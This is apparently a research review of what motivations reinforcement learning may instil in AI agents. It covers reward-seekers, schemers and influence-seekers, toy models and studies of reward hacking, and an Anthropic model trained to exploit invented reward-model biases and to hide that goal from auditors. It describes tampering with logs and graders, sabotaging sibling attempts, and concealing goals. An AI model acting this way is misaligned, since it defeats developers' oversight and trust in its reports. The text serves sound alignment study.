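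A kludge gets the maximum reward only if its parts have the right weights. A model that cared too much about comments might neglect the program. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied training with several rewards at once. They found that when one objective is much easier than the others, a model often concentrates on it even if the developers give it a lower weight. A model good at pursuing the weighted total would have followed the weights. The models were small, but their behaviour looks more like separate habits that grew at different speeds. One remedy is to give the easier reward only when the model has met a threshold on the harder one. For the coding agent, the reward model's score would then count only if the program passed enough tests.

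Mallen's main argument against kludges is that a model with a separate habit for each kind of task has no suitable habit for a new kind, whereas a model that wants reward can work out what the new grader will accept. Language models similarly learn general rules about text because these help with many documents, although a commenter on the essay noted that larger models also memorise a larger share of their training text. Mallen also thinks it highly plausible that developers use only a few kinds of reward function, in which case one motivation for each might be enough.

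### A hundred attempts

According to the correlation argument, the agent will move towards whichever signal best matches reinforcement. In a simplified case without the reward model, the update reinforces every attempt that passes its tests. Of the agent's 100 attempts, 60 are correct, and all of these pass. The other 40 are wrong, but 6 of them pass because the tests miss the mistake.

| Number of attempts | Correct? | Passed? | Stored reward | Reinforced? |
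| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | Yes | Yes | 1 | Yes |
| 6 | No | Yes | 1 | Yes |
| 34 | No | No | 0 | No |

Correctness matches reinforcement in 94 of 100 attempts, while the test verdict and the stored reward each match it in all 100. So the verdict predicts reinforcement better than correctness does, but we can't say whether the stored reward predicts it better than the verdict does.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach introduced a useful term for such comparisons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997), C screens off A from E if, once we know C, learning A doesn't change the probability of E:

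P(E | A and C) = P(E | C)

In this example, a correct program always receives reinforcement, while a wrong one has a 15% chance (6 in 40). If we know that a program passed, its chance is 100% whether or not it is correct, so the verdict screens off correctness from reinforcement. The reverse doesn't hold, because among the wrong programs, only those that passed received reinforcement.

We can't separate the verdict from the stored reward in this way, because we would need to know how often the update reinforces a program that passed but has a stored reward of 0, or one that failed but has a stored reward of 1. No such attempts exist, so these probabilities are undefined.

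If the program fails in one more attempt but a software fault stores a 1, the update reads the 1 and reinforces the attempt. The stored reward has then matched reinforcement in all 101 attempts, while the verdict has matched it in 100, so the correlation argument now gives a reason to prefer the stored reward.

However, a better match gives a goal an advantage in training only if the goal changes what the agent does. If the fault strikes at random, an agent that wants a high stored reward cannot cause it, so it will write the same programs and earn the same reward as one that wants to pass the tests. Training favours the stored reward over the verdict only if the agent can predict or cause such faults.

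The same is true of the six wrong programs that passed. An agent trying to write correct code could have written them by mistake, and it would have earned 66 rewards. An agent that wants to pass the tests will earn more only if it can pass where the first agent would fail. If it could get 10 of the 34 failing programs through, perhaps by making them return the exact values that the tests expect, it would earn 76. If it can't tell where the tests are weak, it will also earn 66, even though the verdict predicts reward better than correctness does. Mallen makes the related point in a footnote that a correlation matters here only if it holds up when the AI acts on it.

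Screening off also doesn't rule out the task as a goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an event can screen off an earlier cause just because it comes between that cause and the effect. The earlier event still causes the effect. Writing correct code leads to reinforcement through the verdict, so an agent that pursues correct code will usually be reinforced.

### The copy in the log

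The log also held the correct reward in all 100 original attempts. The logged value predicted reinforcement just as well as the value used in the update, but it had no effect on the update.

The log predicts reinforcement the way a barometer predicts a storm. A fall in air pressure lowers the mercury and brings the storm, so the mercury predicts bad weather well, but pushing it down by hand won't make it rain. Similarly, changing a 0 to a 1 in the log gets the coding agent no reinforcement, whereas changing the number used in the update does.

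So whether training favours a desire for a high number in the log depends on the agent's abilities. An agent that can't edit the log has to pass the tests, which raises both numbers. If it later learns to edit the log, and does that instead of finishing its program in 10 of the 66 attempts that would have succeeded, it will receive reinforcement only 56 times. Training will then weaken the desire, or at least the habit of acting on it by editing the log.

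The two copies of the reward are equally good predictors until the agent edits one of them, so the correlation argument doesn't favor either one on ordinary training data. Training can favor one copy over the other only after the agent has tried tampering.

### Return

The next quantity after the stored reward is the return. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 when its program builds without errors, then makes a change and gets 0 because the tests fail. With no discounting, the actions before the build have a return of 1 and the later change has a return of 0. We can tell from these returns which actions the update will reinforce, but not from the episode's total reward of 1. The return also screens off the reward from reinforcement, because once we know an action's return, it makes no difference whether the reward came at once or two steps later.

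The correlation argument therefore implies that the agent should care more about return than reward. Mallen described such an agent in a January 2026 essay for Redwood Research and called it a return-on-the-action seeker. At each step, it seeks only the return on its current action.

In most training, this agent would act the same as one that wants the highest total reward. With a single reward at the end, the return and the total are the same number. When rewards arrive along the way, the agent can't change those it has already received, so the action with the highest return also gives the highest total. Redwood Research points out that ordinary discounting doesn't make an agent's earlier and later actions conflict either.

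The two goals lead to different behaviour if the training process judges actions in the same episode by different standards. One proposed method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, adds a term to each action's return based on whether an overseer approves of that action. An agent that wants a high return would try to win approval for each step, while one that wants only the reward at the end would ignore approval. Mallen suggests that developers could use this method to produce return-seekers, though it may instead produce a mixture of other motivations.

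Mallen finds return-seeking somewhat less plausible if each action is a single token, because the model can do little computation per token. But the model wouldn't need to reason about return for every token. It might have worked out earlier what to do, or learned habits that usually lead to a high return.

### Advantage

The software then turns the return into an advantage. Suppose four attempts at a task each earn a reward of 1 for passing or 0 for failing, and the software uses the group's average as the baseline. If all four pass, the average is 1, every advantage is 0, and the weights don't change. If one passes and three fail, the average is 0.25, so the successful attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each of the others has −0.25.

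GRPO divides the advantage by the standard deviation, here about 0.43, which raises the successful attempt's advantage from 0.75 to about 1.73. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a variant that compares each attempt with the average of the others. This multiplies the undivided advantages by 4/3, so the successful attempt's becomes 1 and the failures' scale by the same factor.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that with right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO's update for a task is the group's standard deviation times the difference between two averages. These are the average gradient for the correct answers and the average gradient for the wrong ones. If k of the G attempts in a group are correct, the standard deviation is

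σ = √(k(G − k)) / G

The spread of test results within a group is largest when half the attempts pass and zero when they all get the same result. If each attempt passes with probability p, a group of G attempts has a pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ chance of producing no update. On a collection of about 215,000 mathematics problems, Bay and Yearick found that 44% of groups of eight would produce no update.

Training the agent in our example on groups of four attempts would change the earlier count considerably. Suppose every attempt has a 66% chance of passing, whatever the task. When one attempt passes, the chance that the other three in its group also pass is 0.66³, or about 29%. About 19 of the 66 passing attempts would therefore receive no reinforcement, even though each has a stored reward of 1. The stored reward would match reinforcement in about 81 of 100 attempts, while the sign of the advantage would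 match it in all 100.

The advantage now predicts better than the stored reward by about 19 attempts in 100, a much bigger lead than the verdict had over correctness. This would be a strong reason to expect advantage-seekers if goals simply moved to the best predictor. But an agent that can affect only its own result should do the same thing whether it wants reward or advantage. If the other three results are fixed, passing instead of failing raises an attempt's reward by 1 and the group's average by 0.25, so the attempt's advantage rises by 0.75 whether the others passed or failed. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the size of this gain, but passing is still better.

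Training would favour an agent that wants advantage over one that wants reward only if the attempts could affect one another. When all four attempts are about to pass, an agent that wants reward has no reason to interfere, because it will get 1 anyway. An agent that wants advantage could raise its own from 0 to 0.75 by making the other three fail. Mallen lists this kind of agent, a zero-sum reward seeker, among further possibilities and notes that GRPO would reinforce successful sabotage.

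The advantage also doesn't reliably show where the reward came from. Liu and colleagues consider two attempts at a task with two rewards, each worth 0 or 1, which the software adds together. If one attempt earns neither reward, GRPO gives the other the same advantage whether it earned one reward or both. If three attempts each total 1, they all get an advantage of zero, even if two earned the point by passing the tests and one earned it from the reward model. An engineer who saw only the advantages couldn't tell whether the agent was getting better at passing tests or at scoring well with the reward model.

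### Influence after the update

Mallen uses the term fitness-seekers for agents that want influence in deployment, or something that leads closely to it, for its own sake. Reward-seekers, return-seekers and influence-seekers are all fitness-seekers. Influence-seekers want to keep affecting the model's behaviour even if this means giving up some reward.

The clipping described earlier could favour influence-seekers. Imagine an agent choosing between a certain return of 1.5 and a 10% chance of 20. The gamble has the higher expected return, 2 against 1.5. But if returns above 2 bring no extra reinforcement because of clipping, the gamble is reinforced as if its expected return were only 0.2, which is 10% of 2. An agent that wanted a high return would gamble, while an influence-seeker would take the 1.5. Mallen thinks training might just as plausibly produce an agent that wants return but doesn't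 care how large it is above some level.

Influence also differs from reward because developers test a model before deploying it and may retrain or discard one that behaves badly. Mallen describes an "honest test", in which developers give the model real control of its reward in an isolated computer system and tell it the truth about the situation. A reward-seeker that believes them will take the maximum reward even though this may stop them from deploying it, while an influence-seeker will decline to improve its chances of deployment. Once we add such tests to the graph, reward no longer screens off the agent's actions from its influence, because two models with the same training reward may have different chances of reaching users.

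This test depends on the model trusting its developers. A reward-seeker that expects them to interrupt and retrain it might also decline the offer. If developers repeatedly train against models that take the reward, they may only teach later models to disbelieve the offer. Redwood Research suggests that developers could build a reputation for honesty with the model, but warns that this might not work.

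The chain continues past influence to its consequences, such as more paperclips in the distant future. Mallen calls an agent a schemer if it wants one of these consequences and seeks influence as a means to it. A sufficiently patient and skilled schemer may earn as much reward in training as a reward-seeker does. Højmark and colleagues use "reward-seeking" for both a model that values its grader's approval for its own sake and one that wants it to protect another goal.

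### Does "nearest to the update" name a stopping point?

The coding agent's software turns the stored reward into a return and then an advantage before changing the weights, so the stored reward is not the quantity closest to the update. The closest might be an entry in the list of weight changes, and nobody in this debate expects an agent to want a particular entry to be large. Both points count against defending the correlation argument by saying that the agent settles on whichever quantity is closest to the update.

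How close something is also depends on how we draw the graph. Mallen calls a cause close if it explains much of the variation in which patterns gain influence, and does so in few steps. An engineer could draw the stored reward as one step or as three (a program's output, a file and a value in memory). The software would work the same way, but the second graph would have two more steps between the tests and the update. Because the number of steps depends on how much detail we draw, we can't use it to predict what a network will learn to pursue.

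Mallen concludes that, among fitness-seekers, reward-seekers "aren't particularly privileged". Reward-seeking is plausible because one simple goal works for every task and the agent doesn't need to work out how reward would serve some further purpose. A desire for return or influence also has both features. Mallen expects the boundaries between these goals to blur in real models, and uses "reward-seeker" loosely, to include an agent that wants a high score from the reward model or to do well by the training criteria.

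Even "reward on the current episode" could mean several things. An episode isn't always one conversation. If developers separately reward a model for admitting its mistakes after a task, the admission belongs to a different episode from the work. There may also be no reward in deployment. Redwood Research suggests that a reward-seeker might then act as if it were still in training, in case it is, or act on its other motivations.

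Mallen also mentions targets that don't lie on the path from actions to influence. A model might come to value some internal activity that usually accompanied success, much as a person might value feeling happy. Training might also change what a model believes instead of what it wants. If a model gets a low reward for refusing to write a wrong answer directly into its code, it may conclude that its developers wanted the wrong answer, and write it next time to be helpful. We could tell this model from a reward-seeker by convincing it that its developers didn't want the wrong answer and checking whether it still writes it.

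### What else affects the outcome

Many motivations can earn the maximum reward, so we can't determine from Mallen's graph which one a model will have. Mallen compares the problem to Bayesian inference. Training acts like evidence for motivations that earn reward, but the result also depends on how likely each motivation was before training. Several considerations bear on those initial likelihoods, and they don't all favour the same motivations.

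A single goal that covers every task may take fewer weights to represent than a collection of habits. This favours reward-seekers and schemers over kludges. But a goal that is simple to describe may still need a complex network, because the network must also compute how to achieve the goal in each case.

Speed favours kludges, because a habit such as "write long comments" takes less computation than working out what the grader rewards. It also favours reward-seekers over schemers, which have to consider how reward serves a distant goal. A commenter objected that training selects against a slow motivation only if the slowness lowers its reward, so speed is already part of selection. Mallen agreed that this is true in some cases, such as when long answers are penalised. But a network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps of reasoning it can do before each token, whatever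 the reward.

There are also far more possible long-term goals than kinds of fitness-seeking, which might make a schemer more likely. Another commenter replied that we can't infer anything from the number of goals unless we know how likely a neural network is to learn each one. This seems right, and nobody in the discussion offered such an estimate. A schemer might also turn into a reward-seeker if it only has to earn reward in training, because the part of the network that represents its original goal may gradually disappear from lack of use.

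Pretraining on text still has a large effect on the behaviour of current language models, according to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. Many of them probably finish reinforcement learning without ever trying some tricks that would have earned more reward. If graders catch and penalise a crude version of a trick a few times early in training, the model may never try a subtler version that would have worked. Mallen grants that a graph of a single episode won't be much help if training depends this heavily on the order of events.

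Developers can also change which motivations earn the most reward. They can correct the wrong tests, so that a model motivated to write correct code loses less reward. They can also change the instructions, which is called inoculation prompting. In the median task, they might tell the model to make every test pass, including any that are wrong. A model motivated to follow instructions would then earn the full score for the tests, and training would be less likely to replace that motivation with a desire for reward.

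Some training aims more directly at a model's character. A commenter pointed out that Anthropic trains its models on documents about those models and that OpenAI teaches its models a written specification. The commenter thought these methods were more promising than relying on reward. Mallen replied that much of this training uses reinforcement learning anyway, and that the graph can include any process that makes some patterns more influential than others.

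### When the model thinks about what it wants

A commenter who otherwise praised the essay said that its model left out reflection, in which an AI thinks about its own goals and perhaps revises them. In May 2026 the essay's author, Mallen, agreed that this was a serious omission and wrote that reflection might turn out to be the main cause of AI motivations.

Mallen's January essay for Redwood Research gives two reasons why a model might stop wanting reward after reflection. First, if the model also has a weak long-term goal, it has a reason to influence what it will want in future, which a desire for reward on the current episode doesn't provide. Second, the idea of reward may stop making sense in situations unlike training. For example, a model with full control of its reward process would have to decide which number counted as its reward, and its training might never have settled that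 question.

Such changes could spread without any update to the weights. If many copies of a model share a memory store, a note one copy writes about its goals can affect what the others do. In the May 2026 clarification, Mallen compared this to human culture, which explains many human desires that natural selection doesn't. Mallen expected culture to matter more for AIs once they could work for long periods without their errors accumulating.

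Some models may also keep learning after release. A reader asked how the graph would apply to them, since it shows deployment coming after training. Mallen suggested choosing a particular moment in deployment and tracing the causes of influence at that moment.

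## A mathematical model of when reasoning about reward displaces task habits

Mallen's graph shows which motivations earn the most reward, but not how long a rare one would take to displace a common one. How long that takes affects Turner's argument that goals formed early tend to last. In the 2026 essay *Physics of RL*, Meinke uses a small mathematical model to work out when a habit of reasoning about reward would take over, even if a policy starts by using it very rarely.

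### One task

The model sorts a policy's attempts into two kinds. In some, the policy reasons about how to get reward. In the rest, it relies on habits suited to the task. Let p be the share of attempts that reason about reward, u their success rate, and v the success rate of the others. If a success earns 1 and a failure 0, then

Expected reward = pu + (1 − p)v

The gradient of this with respect to the log-odds of p has the same form as the one for the agent that might enter a maze to find a blueberry:

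p(1 − p)(u − v)

Suppose reasoning about reward succeeds 60% of the time and task habits succeed 50%. The gradient is 0.025 when the policy uses each approach in half its attempts, but only about 0.001 when it reasons about reward in 1% of attempts. If the success rates never changed, raising that share from 1% to 2% would take almost half as long as raising it from 1% to 50%.

In practice both success rates improve, which is where the model becomes more interesting. Meinke calls u − v the skill gap, and gives each skill a learnability, a constant that sets how fast it improves with practice. The policy practises each skill only in the attempts that use it, and either skill can eventually reach a success rate of 100%. The following equations are a reconstruction from the essay's description, with a dot marking the rate of change during training:

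log-odds of p: ż = a · p(1 − p)(u − v)

log-odds of u: ẋ = b · p · u(1 − u)

log-odds of v: ẏ = c · (1 − p) · v(1 − v)

The parameters b and c are the learnabilities of the two skills, and a sets how fast the policy changes its mix of approaches. If all three equal 1 and p starts at 1%, task habits reach a success rate of 60% after about 1.7 units of training time. Doubling p would take more than 500 units, even if the skill gap stayed at 0.1. Task habits therefore catch up long before reward reasoning has spread, and training then makes reward reasoning rarer. If p starts at 50% instead, both skills get equal practice at first, so reward reasoning keeps its lead and continues to spread.

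Meinke finds two ways reward reasoning can displace task habits on a single task. It can start with a higher success rate while the task habits improve slowly, or start with the same success rate and improve fast enough to overtake them. A commenter on the essay thought the second possibility was a useful addition to Mallen's account. Thinking about the grader might help a model discover good strategies and reuse them elsewhere. But the commenter thought it quite plausible that motives tied to a particular task make its best strategies easier to notice and learn.

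This supports Turner in one respect. If a policy first thinks about reward after its task habits already succeed every time, reasoning about reward cannot earn it any more than those habits do. However, the model assumes that task habits can reach full reward. The robot whose trainer judged the room from the doorway could never earn full reward by cleaning properly. With that permanent gap, the gradient would always favour reasoning about reward, though the effect might take a very long time to matter.

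### Why more tasks can help a rare habit

Turner granted that every kind of task could strengthen a habit of thinking about reward, while only a few kinds give practice in any one task habit. Meinke uses "transfer" to mean the effect that learning on one task has on behaviour in another. The model has separate transfer rates for the tendency to reason about reward, the skill of doing so, and the task habits.

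Suppose an agent trains on N identical tasks, and an update on one task changes its reward reasoning on each of the others half as much as it does on the first. If transfers add up, as Meinke assumes, the agent learns reward reasoning on each task 1 + (N − 1)/2 times as fast as it would from that task alone. With 100 tasks, that is about 50 times as fast. If task habits don't transfer at all, the agent learns them no faster. Dividing a fixed number of attempts among more tasks doesn't change this comparison, because it slows all three kinds of learning equally.

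Solving the reconstructed equations with the same starting success rates gives a threshold between 140 and 150 tasks. Reward reasoning spreads fast enough to stay ahead of the task habits only above this threshold; otherwise the habits catch up and reward reasoning dies out. If p starts at 0.1% instead of 1%, the threshold is about ten times as high, because when p is small the outcome depends on p multiplied by the speed-up from transfer.

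This would give a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, and Meinke reports an approximately straight line in *Physics of RL*. Meinke calls the smallest sufficient number of tasks the critical diversity. Meinke also simulated tasks that differed in their starting success rates and learnabilities, with more transfer between similar tasks. The lines were again nearly straight, with similar slopes for three arrangements of tasks. Meinke adjusted each arrangement so that its threshold fell in a convenient range, so the simulations can't be used to estimate how many tasks a real model would need.

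The threshold depends on reward reasoning having some advantage at the start and on task habits transferring poorly between tasks. If task habits in the example transferred as well as reward reasoning does, adding tasks would speed up all three kinds of learning equally, so a rare habit that lost out in training on one task would still lose out in training on a thousand.

### Costs, shared skills and arithmetic

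A commenter pointed out that some general habits, such as arithmetic, have nothing to do with reward. Arithmetic probably transfers well, and a model can be good at it without seeking reward. This seriously limits the diversity argument, because a wide range of tasks favours whatever works across them, which could be careful reading, checking one's work or following instructions. Reasoning about reward would need some further advantage over these habits, such as passing tests that contain mistakes.

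The same commenter wanted the model to include a penalty for learning and using each skill. If one general skill can replace hundreds of separate ones, such a penalty favours it, however rarely the policy uses it at first. But if reward reasoning works only when the policy already has the task skill, the policy might do better to improve that skill and skip the extra reasoning. Suppose thinking about the grader raises the success rate from 0.50 to 0.52, but the extra tokens bring a penalty of 0.03. The gap is then −0.01, and training makes the habit rarer. Meinke explicitly sets aside penalties of this kind when claiming that training always favours reward-seeking.

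The model also treats the two skills as independent, which Meinke considers unrealistic. A coding model trying to make its median function pass the tests still has to know how to sort a list. Meinke suggests a version in which practice at the task also improves reward reasoning, but not the reverse. Reward reasoning would then be more likely to displace task habits than in the published version. Task habits couldn't catch up through practice alone, so the result would depend on how often knowledge of the grader changes the best answer and how much effort it takes to use that knowledge.

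### One number for several ideas of reward

Passing the threshold doesn't show which signal a model pursues. A commenter tested the essay's definition of reward-seeking with an AI health coach whose reward depends on its user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps. The coach might take control of its reward signal and set it as high as possible, force the user to exercise on pain of death, or suggest sensible routines and offer encouragement. The commenter assumed that only taking control of the signal would count as reward-seeking, but Meinke replied that suggesting routines and offering encouragement is perfectly consistent with it too.

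Meinke said the model does not specify whether an AI thinks of reward as the grader's wishes, the weight update or a number in memory. All three ideas count towards p and usually earn the same reward in training, so neither the skill gap nor the number of tasks would favour one over another.

The commenter also distinguished whether an AI plans ahead from whether it treats its grading process as something it could change. An AI might plan carefully to satisfy a grader without considering whether to change the grader's software. Adding more coding tasks could strengthen such planning without giving the AI any practice at tampering. So the model, like Finnveden's argument, gives a reason to expect an AI's idea of reward to move towards the grader but not beyond it.

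### The effect of the starting state

In Meinke's one-task model, a rare habit can lose even when it initially works better. Geodesic, an AI safety organisation in Cambridge, England, has studied a related case where two approaches work equally well. Its 2026 toy models describe a language model that has learned from text and examples and is about to start reinforcement learning.

In the simplest version of the model, a policy chooses among three approaches, two that earn the same high reward and one that earns less. The update to each approach's weight is its probability times its advantage, so the more common of the two high-reward approaches gets the larger update. Suppose a policy completes its task to help the user in 30% of attempts, completes it to get reward in 10%, and fails in the other 60%. If success earns 1 and failure earns 0, the average reward is 0.4 and both successful approaches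 have an advantage of 0.6. The update is then 0.18 for helping the user and 0.06 for getting reward.

By the time these updates have raised the policy's success rate to 94%, the helpful motive accounts for about 86% of attempts and the desire for reward for about 8%. The ratio between them has risen from 3:1 to about 10:1, although they always earned the same reward. The earlier claim that equally rewarded ways of thinking keep their proportions therefore holds only if there is no worse approach for them to replace. In Geodesic's model, an early lead grows as long as some attempts still fail. Reward-seeking would gain in the same way if it were the more common motive at the start.

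When each update is based on a limited number of attempts, chance affects which approach wins. Geodesic simulated many runs that began with the two good approaches equally likely. Different runs came to favour different approaches, depending on which one they happened to sample early. Larger batches and smaller learning rates reduced this variation between runs.

A good start matters less if the approaches earn different rewards. In another version of the model, honest work earns 0.8 on average because the policy can't solve every task, while a cheat that always works earns 1. If honest work starts at 30% of attempts and cheating at 1%, the first update to honest work is 22 times as large as the update to cheating. But once the policy works honestly 99% of the time and cheats the other 1%, its average reward is 0.802. Honest work now earns slightly less than that average, so training begins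 to replace it. Geodesic found that policies in this model can learn honest work first and then turn to cheating if training continues. Some sampled runs that started in favour of honest work still learned to cheat early.

These results qualify Turner's argument about early goals without refuting it. An early goal can persist against an equally rewarded rival, but a rival that consistently earns more reward eventually overcomes its head start. This may take longer than any real training run. Geodesic's models also contain only one task, so they don't show how a head start would compare with the effect of diversity.

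### Choosing between two ready-made policies

*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) proves both parts of this pattern for a mixture of fixed policies. Training drives out policies that earn less than the maximum, and among those that earn the maximum, it widens any initial lead. The paper also tests the first part on a language model.

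The researchers first taught the model to answer multiple-choice questions, each labelled A or B, as one of two characters. Alice answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, while Bob does the opposite. After this stage, the model used each name about half the time. The researchers then trained it with reinforcement learning on A questions, rewarding only correct answers, and it came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions and fell from 40% to zero on B questions, even though the underlying questions were the same.

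Reinforcement learning can evidently change which policy a language model uses without removing the ability the other policy relied on. But this was an easy case, because Bob earned nothing on A questions. A habit of reasoning about reward might have to displace task habits with an advantage of only a few percentage points.

In a further experiment, Barzdukas and colleagues built a model so that training it on any three of six kinds of question taught it to refuse the other three. Training on several kinds of task therefore doesn't guarantee a habit that works everywhere. If the model already contains a policy that covers only the training tasks, training may select it.

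### Wrong answers that many tasks accept

The closest test of the diversity argument concerns a wrong answer rather than a way of thinking. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a very small network on 64 multiplication problems. For each problem, the grader accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. They varied how many problems shared a wrong answer but kept the total number of grading errors constant.

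Before reinforcement learning, about 13% of the accepted answers were wrong. When every problem had a different wrong answer, training reduced this to 2.5%. When all 64 problems shared the same wrong answer, the average after training was 16%, though results varied a lot between runs. With a higher learning rate, the shared wrong answer took over much more clearly. When each problem had its own copy of the network, the number of problems sharing the answer no longer mattered.

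All the problems normally change the same weights. Each problem that accepts a wrong answer makes the network more likely to give that answer on other problems, and each problem that rejects it makes the network less likely to. In the simplest version of the analysis by Li and colleagues, training strengthens a wrong answer overall when the share of problems that accept it exceeds the network's average pass rate. If the network passes half its problems, training strengthens a wrong answer accepted on 70% of them and weakens one accepted on 30%. This threshold rises with the pass rate, so training might strengthen a wrong answer early on and weaken it later.

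This supports Meinke's assumption that transfer can determine which habits survive. However, the number of problems was always 64, so the threshold was the share of tasks on which a habit works, not the number of tasks. Adding a hundred tasks on which graders punish a trick could make the trick rarer. A habit of working out what each grader accepts could succeed on both the old and new tasks, but this network was much too simple to have one.

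Larger models show similar dependence between tasks. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs in which language models could exploit loopholes in coding problems. They defined the onset of reward hacking as the first step at which at least half of the attempts used a loophole. Models that hacked more often at the start didn't always reach onset sooner, so the starting rate alone wasn't enough to predict onset.

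Deng and colleagues' simulator tracks how often a model solves each problem correctly, hacks it or does something else. It uses past runs to estimate how each outcome on one problem changes the chances of each outcome on the others, which makes it a fitted version of Meinke's idea of transfer. After fitting it to ten runs of a small model, they predicted the typical onset for eight new training plans on a larger model with an error of 11.3%. Using five actual runs of each plan to predict its other runs gave an error of about 24%.

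Some of their results fit the account of how rare habits begin. Hacking could begin earlier when the model made more attempts at each problem. If a model hacks in 1% of attempts, a group of 16 attempts has about a 15% chance of containing a hack, and a group of 64 about 47%. Hacking also began earlier when training started with easy problems than it did with many other orders. The researchers suggest that correct answers are rare on the hard problems that come later, so hacking has less competition. In Meinke's model, v would then be low and the skill gap wide.

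Deng and colleagues measured hacking, which a model can learn as a narrow trick, so their results don't show how often it reasoned about reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, measured how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about its grader, and found that this dependence tended to increase during training. Like Meinke, they argue that tracking the grader works in many environments. But they followed one training run, so we can't tell whether the variety of its tasks caused the increase.

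Meinke proposes a more direct experiment, in which researchers would find tasks where reasoning about reward helps a language model, then use examples to make that reasoning common enough for a short training run to reinforce. They would train the model on single tasks to measure the skill gap, learnability and transfer, and then on larger sets of tasks. If the diversity argument is right, reasoning about reward should displace task habits from a lower starting rate when the model trains on more tasks.

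## A language model trained to please its reward model

In Meinke's model, reasoning about reward starts as a rare habit and spreads only under certain conditions. Researchers at Anthropic instead deliberately trained a language model to seek high scores from a reward model. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes how they taught the language model that reward models make certain mistakes, trained it to exploit most of them, and checked whether it would exploit the rest. They mainly wanted a model with a known hidden goal so that other teams could practise finding it, but the experiment also tests whether a signal from the training process can work as a general goal.

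### Fifty-two invented biases

The researchers began by making up 52 biases that reward models might have. One was that reward models give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, even omelette recipes. Another was that they give higher scores to Python code with variable names in camelCase, a style Python programmers usually avoid. A third was that they give lower scores to answers that tell sick people to see a doctor.

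Next, the researchers used a language model to write many documents about these biases, such as blog posts, academic papers and webinar transcripts. The documents credited the discovery to a fictional Oxford study. The researchers then trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, to predict the documents' text, much as it had been trained on ordinary text in pretraining. This taught the model about the biases, but one of the researchers wrote in an online discussion that this stage alone didn't make it exploit them.

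For the second stage, the researchers set five biases aside and trained Haiku to exploit the other 47. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes this stage as supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, Haiku learned to imitate sample answers from a model that had received special instructions. The reinforcement learning then rewarded it for exploiting the biases. Finally, the researchers gave Haiku requests where one of the five held-out biases applied, and checked whether its answers exploited that bias.

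### The biases that training never rewarded

The 52 behaviours have nothing in common except that, according to the documents, reward models give them high scores. If training had given Haiku a separate habit for each of the 47 biases, like the kludges in Mallen's essay, it should not have shown the other five behaviours, because learning to put chocolate in soup does not teach any of them. A model that aimed for a high score from the reward model should have adopted those five too, since it had learned from the documents that they would raise its score.

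Haiku adopted the held-out biases. One favours ending a requested poem with an extra verse about the poem itself. Haiku did this increasingly often during training, although training never rewarded it, and the finished model added such a verse about 85% of the time when asked for a one-line poem. Another held-out bias favours telling people to call 911 when the conversation concerns the law. Researchers sampled 50 continuations of an answer that had just listed some law schools, and 42% of them mentioned calling 911. Another 56% urged the user to vote, a trained bias meant for political discussions. These figures come from single prompts, so they are better evidence that the model could behave this way than of how often it did.

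However, the documents described the held-out biases alongside the others, so Haiku might have learned to do everything it did in the Oxford study without aiming to satisfy reward models. To check this, the researchers also told it about new biases during testing. They showed it several news articles, one of which mentioned a preference, such as a liking for bullet points, and asked a question about a different article. In some versions the preference belonged to a reward model, and in others to someone else, such as an academic reviewer or a mathematician. They measured how much more often Haiku followed the preference when it belonged to a reward model.

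| What the model might have learned | Exploits the 47 trained biases? | Exploits the 5 held-out biases? | Favours a reward model's newly described preference? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A habit for each trained bias | Yes | No | No |
| To do whatever the Oxford study lists | Yes | Yes | No |
| To do whatever reward models rate highly | Yes | Yes | Yes |

This difference grew by 11 percentage points over Haiku's training. That supports the last row of the table, though the change is modest for a model that supposedly does whatever reward models rate highly. Haiku may have followed the preferences it had learned from many documents much more readily than one it had just read about.

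### Inside the network

Anthropic also used a sparse autoencoder to look for the model's idea of a reward model inside the network. This tool breaks a network's activations down into features, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept. While Haiku was writing a recipe, features for reward-model biases were active alongside features for cooking. Switching the bias features on and off changed whether the model added chocolate.

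Further work at Anthropic found a feature that, in ordinary documents, is active almost only on text about the Oxford study or its biases. It was active in all 100 short chats the researchers tried, whatever the subject, but in only one when they presented the same questions without the chat format. The biases had apparently become part of Haiku's role as an assistant, even before a user asked for something they would affect, such as a recipe or a poem.

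Suppressing this group of features had a large effect on the held-out behaviours. In one poem, it cut the probability of the extra verse from about 48% to about 12%. After the list of law schools, mentions of 911 fell from 42% to 6%, and encouragement to vote disappeared.

The chocolate bias worked differently. When a user asked for the best soup ingredient in one word, Haiku answered "Chocolate", but ordinary cooking features contributed most to that answer, so training had evidently built a direct habit as well. The bias features still mattered, because suppressing them changed the answer to "vegetables". The habits Turner describes and a goal about the grader can therefore exist in the same network and produce the same word, and we couldn't have told them apart by counting how often the model recommended chocolate.

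### What the model admits

At first Haiku readily admitted that it wanted a high score. The researchers then trained it to hide this, partly by teaching it that reward models penalise such admissions. They gave the model to four teams who didn't know how it had been trained. Three teams worked out that it was exploiting errors in reward models. The fourth team failed, and was the only one without access to the training data.

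The fastest team needed one researcher and 90 minutes, and used a sparse autoencoder to find the documents about the biases. But a simple search of the training data for text about unwanted AI behaviour worked equally well. Ordinary training is unlikely to involve a small set of documents that explains a model's goal, so the three successes are weak evidence of how easily researchers could find a goal that arose without such documents.

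The model's own account isn't much help either, because developers can change what a model says about its behaviour without changing the behaviour. After an open-weight copy of the model was trained not to confess, it almost never did, but it exploited the biases as much as before. Anthropic reports that in AuditBench, a 2026 collection of models with hidden behaviours, the most effective training of this kind brought confession rates below 2%. Without it, models that had learned their behaviour from synthetic documents confessed on more than half of the test prompts.

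### The open-weight copy

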